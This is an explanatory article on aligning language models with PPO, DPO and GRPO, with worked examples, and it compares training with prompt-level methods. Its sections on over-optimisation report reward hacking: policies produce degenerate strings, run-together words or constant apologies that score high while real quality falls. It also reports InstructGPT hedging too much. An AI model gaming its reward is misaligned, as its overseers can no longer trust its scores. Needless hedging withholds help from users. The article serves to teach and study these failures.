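# Aligning language models from human preferences with PPO and DPO, and how prompt-level methods compare

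## Two places to align a model: its weights and its prompt

Aligning a language model means changing its behaviour so that its answers fit what people want. Developers can train the model further, which changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Or they can leave the weights as they are and change the prompt, the text the model is given. The two standard training algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which has the same goal but uses a simpler classification loss. Both start from human judgements of which of two answers is better, and researchers who propose a new alignment method usually compare it with at least one of them.

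### What a model computes, and what imitation leaves undone

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text it computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. Software draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

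$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for the language model being trained, which assigns probabilities to possible answers to a prompt.

Pretraining fits these probabilities to a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, a page that opens with one exam question often continues with another, so a model that responds to a question with a second question may be predicting very well.

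The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts, and further training raises the probability of those answers token by token. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this to GPT-3 with about 13,000 prompts, and raters preferred the result to plain GPT-3.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons to go beyond SFT's imitation of human demonstrations. First, the training loss does not separate serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Second, it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. Third, the model continues only human text during training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike any demonstration. The paper's experiment on summaries of Reddit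 posts supports these reasons to a degree. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times larger.

Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. The team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how well SFT would have done on the same budget.

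### From comparisons to scores

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) builds its method on this. Its raters could not have steered a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but they trained it to do one by spending about an hour comparing pairs of short clips and choosing the better one. Similarly, someone who would struggle to write a clear summary of a contract can usually say which of two summaries is clearer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

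Ziegler and colleagues tried asking raters to score answers out of ten, but two good raters would use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the model's changing output. They switched to asking raters to pick the best of four answers.

Comparisons are noisy too. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the choice of raters also matters, because their judgements become the "human preferences" that a model learns.

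The basic unit of data is the *preference pair*: a prompt $x$ with two answers, one that the rater chose, $y_w$, and one that the rater rejected, $y_l$. A pair records an order and says nothing about how much better the chosen answer is. To get from orders to amounts, both PPO and DPO usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that every answer has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer winning depends on the difference between two scores:

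$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose one answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will pick the first answer 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, since only the difference matters. For the same reason, we cannot learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt whether a good answer to one prompt outscores a good answer to another.

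The assumption is convenient but somewhat crude. Giving each answer a single score rules out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the gap between two scores is large enough, but real raters occasionally do. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a poor fit of the Bradley-Terry model as one possible reason for PPO's weak results on a set of human dialogues.

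### The objective that PPO and DPO share

Once answers have scores, the obvious aim is a policy whose answers score high. In practice researchers add a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, estimated by sampling prompts from the data, generating answers with the policy, and averaging their scores. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the policy for moving away from the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To estimate it, one samples answers from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The divergence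 is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are improbable under the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, and it shows what β does:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with the scores 1.2 and 0.4 from before, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 20%. The optimal policy gives that answer a probability of 21% with β = 10, 36% with β = 1, and 99.9% with β = 0.1.

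A tiny β does harm only because the scores contain errors. They are learned from a limited number of comparisons, and training will push the model towards text that scores too high. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a classifier that scored text for positive sentiment in place of human raters. Without the penalty, the trained model produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. With real raters the decline is more gradual. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies under penalties of different strength and had people compare the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation their quality fell while their predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

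The penalty also keeps answers varied. Without it, the policy would settle on a few high-reward answers. If β is too large, the policy stays so close to the SFT model that it learns little from the preference data.

Researchers have to find a value in between by experiment, and the same β can produce different amounts of drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at very different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target distance. Researchers often compare reinforcement learning methods at a fixed KL distance, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), because a method can otherwise gain reward by drifting further.

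### Changing the weights or changing the input

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes fine-tuning and prompting as two ways to adapt a pretrained model to a task. A model with weights θ answers a prompt $x$ with text $y$ drawn from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. PPO and DPO fine-tune θ, while a *prompt-level method* keeps θ fixed and replaces $x$ with another text $x'$.

Suppose a user types "my basil is dying help" and a model that has just finished SFT replies with four paragraphs on growing basil, but most people would prefer a short list of likely causes with a way to check each.

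To fix this in the weights, a team samples pairs of answers to many similar prompts, and raters mark the better answer in each pair. PPO or DPO then adjusts the weights until the short list becomes the more probable reply. After that, a user who types the same five words gets the list, and a user who asks about a sick rosemary bush probably gets one too, although raters never saw that question.

A developer can fix the problem in the prompt without changing the model. One way is to add a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation: "For practical problems, list the likely causes and a check for each." Two or three sample questions with good answers, placed before the user's message, can serve the same purpose. A separate program can also rewrite the user's message: "My basil plant is dying. List the most likely causes, starting with the most common, and tell me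 how to check for each." *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a small model, BPO, to rewrite every request this way.

Access to the weights often decides which method someone can use. PPO and DPO need the weights, which the makers of many leading models do not release, while anyone who can send text to a model can change its prompt. However, a prompt can only bring out behaviour that the frozen weights already produce for some input. Training the weights can go beyond that behaviour, but it alters the model's response to every prompt, including responses nobody meant to change. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public language benchmarks after PPO, and had to mix pretraining updates into the training to recover most of the drop.

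Soft prompt tuning falls between the two. It puts learned vectors, rather than words, in front of the input. This resembles prompting, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it requires tuning parameters, and someone who can only send text to the model can't use it.

In an early comparison of training and prompting, two members of the OpenAI team each spent an hour searching for the best text to put in front of GPT-3's input. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the PPO-trained version of GPT-3, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the winning text 71% of the time. Two hours of work on a prompt therefore closed a good part of the gap, but less than half of it. GPT-3 had no instruction training, so the result is a poor guide to what prompts can do for a model that has already been through SFT.

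### How PPO and DPO became the baselines

A baseline is a method that an experimenter runs alongside a new one, on the same model and the same test, to give the new result something to beat. PPO and DPO came into that role over six years:

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents and simulated robots from human comparisons, using the reinforcement learning algorithms A2C and TRPO rather than PPO.
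- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues brought the idea to a language model, GPT-2, with PPO and the KL penalty.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues scaled it up for summarisation and beat the human-written reference summaries.
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues applied it to instructions of every kind, and raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.
- 2023: Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can optimise the same objective directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

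Song (2026), in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, counts three foundational methods, which are PPO, DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores each answer against the average of several answers to the same prompt. Papers vary in which baselines they use, so readers may want to check which ones were run when a paper reports beating standard baselines. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* tests against nine algorithms, "including the standard PPO and DPO". *CompassDPO* (2026) lists the untrained model, SFT, DPO and four DPO variants, but not PPO.

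*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) claims the best result among the methods it compares on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational skill, with a win rate of 25.15% against 24.60% for DPO. A gain of about half a percentage point on one model is weak evidence, given that Ziegler and colleagues named randomness between training runs as the largest source of variance in their own results. Cheng and colleagues base their claim that BPO outperforms DPO on win-rate differences (comparisons won minus comparisons lost) of 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points on two models.

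In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), the ranking of PPO and DPO depends on the model. Averaged over eight task categories, PPO leads DPO by 4.94 to 4.70 on SmolLM-3B, but DPO leads by 6.45 to 6.23 on Llama-3.2-3B, and the two are level on a third model. SmolLM-3B scored 4.84 before training, so DPO made it slightly worse.

A fair comparison also depends on how much effort went into the baseline. *QA-LIGN* (2025) sets a decent example by training one DPO model for as many steps as its own method and another for eight times as many, which shows that DPO did not lose for lack of training. It also matters whether people or another language model judged the answers, and whether the winner simply wrote longer ones. When the competing method works on the prompt, the result also depends on whether the PPO or DPO model got a carefully written prompt too, or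 only the user's message.

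## Training with PPO: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

PPO needs a score for every answer the policy samples, and people can't supply hundreds of thousands of scores while training runs. A team therefore first trains a reward model on preference pairs, then freezes it and uses its scores in place of the raters' judgements. The whole procedure, including the SFT that comes before it, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

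Small choices in the code matter a good deal in PPO training, but many papers leave them out. Three papers describe them in detail. Ouyang and colleagues describe the training of InstructGPT. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compares variants of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the Reddit summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

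### Training the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues showed each rater between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. This is faster than collecting pairs one at a time, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step fixed the problem.

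Raters disagree often enough to limit how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, a reward model that always picked the answer most raters prefer would match a single rater's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The higher figure applies if every pair is equally hard, and the lower one if raters all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

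The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers replace its last layer, which outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary, with a small layer that starts with random weights and outputs a single number. They then run the prompt and the answer through the network and take the output at the answer's final token as the score. Training ignores the new layer's outputs at earlier tokens, which Huang and colleagues found were almost always negative.

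Training lowers this loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the rater's actual choice. For the earlier pair of answers, with a gap of 0.8 and a predicted probability of 0.69, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer. If the rater chose the other one, the gap is −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.31 at a gap of 0.8 and only 0.05 at a gap of 3. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on it.

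Because the scores have no natural zero, Ouyang's and Huang's teams both shifted them so that human-written answers averaged 0, and both stopped after one pass through the data. Ouyang's team found that changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) by up to 50% made little difference, but more passes quickly led to overfitting.

Reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs ranged from 63% to 72% in these projects. Huang and colleagues' models picked the rater's choice 63%, 67% and 69% of the time, in order of size. Ouyang and colleagues' models reached 72% on raters whose judgements they had trained on and 70% on other raters. Given the ceiling described above, 72% is a fairly good result.

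Accuracy varies widely around the average, depending on the pair. Raters on the summarisation project gave each judgement a confidence score from 1 to 9. Huang and colleagues' largest model got 80% of pairs right at a score of 1, 77% at 9 and about 58% in the middle. They treat 1 as very low confidence and don't explain the 80%. Since accuracy was high at both ends, the scale may have run from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other.

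An accurate reward model does not guarantee a good PPO run. Zheng and colleagues' reward models came close to their final accuracy after about a fifth of the training data, but PPO gave poor results when it started from that early version. The team also examined the test pairs where the scores and the raters disagreed most, including one in which a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. Raters preferred a reply that asked for more detail, but the reward model gave a higher score to a reply that confidently described kleicha as porridge. Such mistakes do more damage in PPO than their frequency suggests, because PPO pushes the language model toward whatever replies score highest.

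### From sampled answers to advantages

PPO uses four models at once. It trains the policy and the critic, and keeps the reference model and the reward model frozen. Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts, which need no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 different prompts and sampled 256,000 answers, or roughly eight per prompt.

The policy generates an answer to each prompt in the batch, and the reward model scores it. The training code then gives every token its own reward. Each token pays its share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the score:

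$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The reward goes down for each token that the policy makes more probable than the reference model does, and up for each token that it makes less probable. Over the whole answer, the net reduction is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's. This is the penalty in the objective that PPO and DPO share.

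A single score at the end doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. The critic helps by predicting, at every position, the total reward still to come. It has the same form as the reward model, with a single number as output. $V(s_t)$ is its prediction just before token $t$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The *advantage* of a token is how much better the outcome was after that token than the critic had predicted.

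PPO usually estimates advantages with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). It starts from the critic's error at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and adds up the errors from the current token onwards, with smaller weights for later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

A discount γ below 1 would make later rewards count for less, but language-model training normally sets γ to 1, so λ alone determines the weights. Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.95.

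Suppose the policy replies to the earlier user with the dying basil with just "Check drainage". The reply is three tokens long, including the end-of-text token. The reward model scores the reply 1.0, and β is 0.05.

| Token | Log ratio to reference | Reward $r_t$ | Critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ | Error $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat{A}_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
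| drainage | −0.2 | 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.29 | 0.35 |
| end of text | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The advantages are easiest to compute backwards. The last one equals its own error, 0.67. The one before it is −0.29 + 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.35, and the first is 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.41.

The word "drainage" shows what λ does. The critic's prediction fell from 0.60 to 0.30 after it, so with λ = 0 the word's advantage would be −0.29 and training would make the word less likely. With λ = 1 the critic's later predictions cancel out, and the advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction before the word, or 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38. Lowering λ lets more of the critic's mistakes into the advantage, while raising it makes the advantage depend more on how this one answer turned out, which is noisy because the policy samples at random.

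Even with λ = 0.95, advantage estimates in longer answers depend heavily on the critic. Huang and colleagues' summaries could be up to 53 tokens long, and at that length the final reward enters the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.95⁵², or about 7%. The rest of the advantage comes from the critic's predictions along the way.

### The clipped update

PPO now changes the policy's weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more probable and tokens with negative ones less probable. Sampling answers is slow, so the algorithm takes several steps on the same batch. However, the advantages describe the policy that generated the answers, and they become less reliable as the weights move away from it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability at sampling time,

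$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range.

If ε = 0.2 and a token with an advantage of +2 has reached a ratio of 1.5, the first term is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective is the smaller of the two, 2.4. Raising the ratio slightly would not change this value, so the gradient for this token is zero. The token's probability has already risen by half since sampling, and one batch does not provide enough evidence to raise it further.

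If the same token has an advantage of −2 instead, the first term is −3.0 and the second is −2.4. The minimum is −3.0, the unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability. The token needs this correction because it was bad but has become more probable, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the weights they share. Clipping would remove the gradient and leave the mistake in place. By taking the minimum, PPO stops moves in the right direction once they have gone far enough, but always allows corrections.

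The reverse holds for low ratios. At a ratio of 0.5 and an advantage of −2, the objective is −1.6 and the gradient is zero, because the bad token has already lost half its probability. If the advantage is +2 instead, the gradient is nonzero.

The clip is a soft limit because steps taken for other tokens can still push a ratio past 1.2. It has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is exactly 1. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, because it would make the ratios differ from 1 before any update. The clip compares the policy with the version that generated the current samples, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, the model from before preference training. A policy can therefore stay within the clip at every iteration and still end up very far from the reference model.

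To finish the iteration, the algorithm trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. In the basil example, the critic had predicted 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30, but the totals were 0.96, 0.98 and 0.97, so training raises all three predictions. The training code then discards the answers and samples a new batch. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this constant need for new samples as the main tradeoff for PPO's stability.

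### Settings that worked

The settings below come from Huang and colleagues' summarisation models and from InstructGPT.

| Setting | Reddit summaries (2024) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight β | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Answers per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4, in one piece | 1, in 8 pieces |
| Answers sampled in total | 1,000,000 | 256,000 |
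| Longest answer | 53 tokens | about 1,000 tokens |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1 |
| Critic's starting point | the reward model | the reward model |

The clip range seems safe to copy, but β is not, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, the first needs twice the β to produce the same policy. Zheng and colleagues found that a β of 0.05 was critical for stable training, but they mention that Anthropic used 0.001 and saw no significant effect from the penalty.

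The reward model learns to score only complete answers, so its score for an answer cut off at the length limit means little. Huang and colleagues give such answers a fixed reward of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish in time. They also warn against the common shortcut of using the end-of-text token as filler when answers in a batch have different lengths, because SFT code ignores filler and the model therefore never learns to stop.

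Starting the critic from the reward model is standard, but it may not matter much. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a critic that started from the SFT model converged to similar results. Training the critic alone for a while before the first policy update helped more, so that the early advantages were not mostly noise. The policy's starting point matters a lot. When the team skipped SFT and ran PPO on the pretrained model, the model's language ability deteriorated badly.

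The two groups differ on rescaling the rewards. Zheng and colleagues recommend normalizing and clipping them. Huang and colleagues found that rescaling led to shorter summaries that won fewer comparisons, although the gap in wins mostly disappeared between summaries of similar length.

Zheng and colleagues combined their preferred choices in a version of PPO called PPO-max. On English prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, human raters preferred the PPO-max model's answers 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time, with the rest ties. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. The team says it aimed for stability rather than the best final quality, so PPO could probably do better on the same model.

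### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on prompts that came mostly from users of OpenAI's service. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. They trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable in training and was a poor starting point for the critic.

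Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers who did not appear in the training data. This result reflects SFT and PPO together, since GPT-3 had been through neither. Comparing the largest InstructGPT with an SFT model of the same size better shows what PPO adds, and raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Raters who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the 40 people who produced it.

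The gains varied by behaviour. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request it produced no less, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it produced more. Measures of social bias did not improve.

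InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that no one could accurately predict the outcome. The team suspects this happened partly because its guidelines told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to do the same.

The benchmarks that suffered from PPO were SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an *alignment tax*. Their remedy of mixing in pretraining updates, which they call PPO-ptx, adds a term to the objective for predicting GPT-3's pretraining text:

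$$\text{objective} = \text{reward} - \text{KL penalty} + \gamma_{\text{ptx}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The team set the weight $\gamma_{\text{ptx}}$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer. The HellaSwag score then rose above GPT-3's, while scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation improved but stayed somewhat below GPT-3's. Raters liked the answers about as much as before.

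Increasing β would have been simpler, but it lowered reward sharply and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. This is probably because the KL penalty only compares the two models on answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts do not use. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar loss on a Chinese exam benchmark, and mixing in pretraining data reduced it there too.

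### When the reward keeps rising and the answers get worse

The decline that Stiennon and colleagues saw in their summaries is called *over-optimisation*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which true quality falls as the reward model's score rises.

Measuring true quality takes a large number of human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgements and treated them as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran PPO against a proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score during training.

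The gold score rose, reached a peak, and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The curve returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. A run that continues until its KL divergence is about seven times its value at the peak has therefore lost everything it gained.

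Larger reward models mainly reduced $b$, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The additional data had to be new, since training on the same data four times made no difference. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a team can't use the curve to work out how many more comparisons to buy.

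Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that scores contain random error, so the highest-scoring answers tend to be ones whose errors happened to be positive. This slows progress but would not by itself make the gold score fall. The fall probably comes from the second, which is that some answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is good, and PPO will then produce answers far longer than any the raters saw.

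When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point earlier, but its gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. On this evidence, the penalty, though standard practice, has about the same effect as ending the run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may depend on their settings, and Zheng and colleagues' experience with stability suggests that the penalty does more in some setups. The experiment also treats a reward model as the truth, so it misses any errors that raters make.

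Over-optimisation is hard to spot in the numbers that people usually watch. In Zheng and colleagues' failed runs the reward rose and the loss curves looked stable, while both human raters and GPT-4 found the answers no better. Other measurements did change:

- The KL divergence from the reference model grew quickly.
- Answers became longer.
- Perplexity fell, which means that the policy gave its own text very high probability, as happens when it repeats a pattern.
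- The distribution of rewards grew a long tail.

Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They had the highest scores in the group on the training objective, even after subtracting the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The summaries left out the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The same code produced good 6.9-billion-parameter models, the best of which won nearly 80% of these comparisons.

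*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained an apology. The policy began to apologise all the time, and the run collapsed. A single apologetic answer looks harmless, so someone has to read a sample of outputs to notice the pattern. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests before trusting a high score.

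### Remedies for over-optimisation

Most remedies for reward hacking either restrict how far the policy can move or try to make the reward model more robust. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues for using both. Slower optimisation does not fix an unreliable score, and the policy will still exploit a better-shaped reward if it is optimised hard enough.

The usual way to make the reward model harder to exploit is to train several and combine their scores, so that a bad answer scores well only if all of them overrate it. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from such ensembles as partial. Other teams average the weights of several reward models, or estimate how uncertain each score is and give less weight to uncertain ones, which *PIRA* describes as too complex for everyday use.

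*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) agrees that restricting the policy reduces over-optimisation but says this also limits what the policy can learn. It instead trains the reward model to generalise better and applies a penalty to the distribution of answers as a whole. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that the policy's internal activations look different when it is exploiting the reward, so its method gives the reward model those activations as an extra input. All three papers propose their own methods, so their criticism of earlier remedies needs some independent confirmation.

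A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, so that it covers the kind of text the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d \log k$ to the gold score. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, which they had not tested. Collecting new comparisons also means paying raters throughout training. Ouyang and colleagues did collect some comparisons on PPO policies, but most of their data came from SFT models.

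DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

### Doing without the critic

The critic is a second large network that needs its own training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists it among the reasons PPO takes a lot of compute. The critic is not mathematically necessary, since an algorithm can learn from a score by comparing it with a simpler baseline. Any baseline that does not depend on the token in question will work, because subtracting it changes only the noise in the gradient and leaves the average the same.

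REINFORCE, a simple early reinforcement learning algorithm, takes the score of the whole answer, subtracts a baseline such as the average of recent scores, and applies the result to every token. An average of recent scores is the same for easy and hard prompts, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt may score above it and be reinforced. Some newer variants sample several answers to each prompt and compare each answer's score with the average of the others.

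GRPO also compares each answer with its group. If the $G$ answers to a prompt have the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update uses the same clipped objective as PPO, usually with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss rather than part of the reward.

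Sampling answers in groups has drawbacks. A batch of 512 answers covers 512 prompts in PPO but only 64 in GRPO with groups of eight. If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the scores are close together, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Four answers with scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 get the same advantages as the four above, although differences that small may just be error in the reward model.

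GRPO and REINFORCE don't assign credit to individual tokens. A long answer with one invented fact gets a single low advantage, and training makes its good sentences less likely along with the bad one. Over many samples this should average out, since the good sentences will also appear in answers that score well, but it takes more data. A critic can in principle detect where an answer goes wrong. But if it predicts poorly halfway through an answer, its token-by-token advantages are mostly noise, and removing it loses little.

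## Training with DPO: a classification loss on preference pairs

DPO drops two of PPO's four models, the critic and the reward model, and keeps the policy and the frozen reference model. Instead of sampling new answers, it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Training raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, much as a reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from the same objective that PPO optimizes, so under certain assumptions the two methods should arrive at the same policy.

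### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from expected reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, both terms are averages over the policy's answers. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

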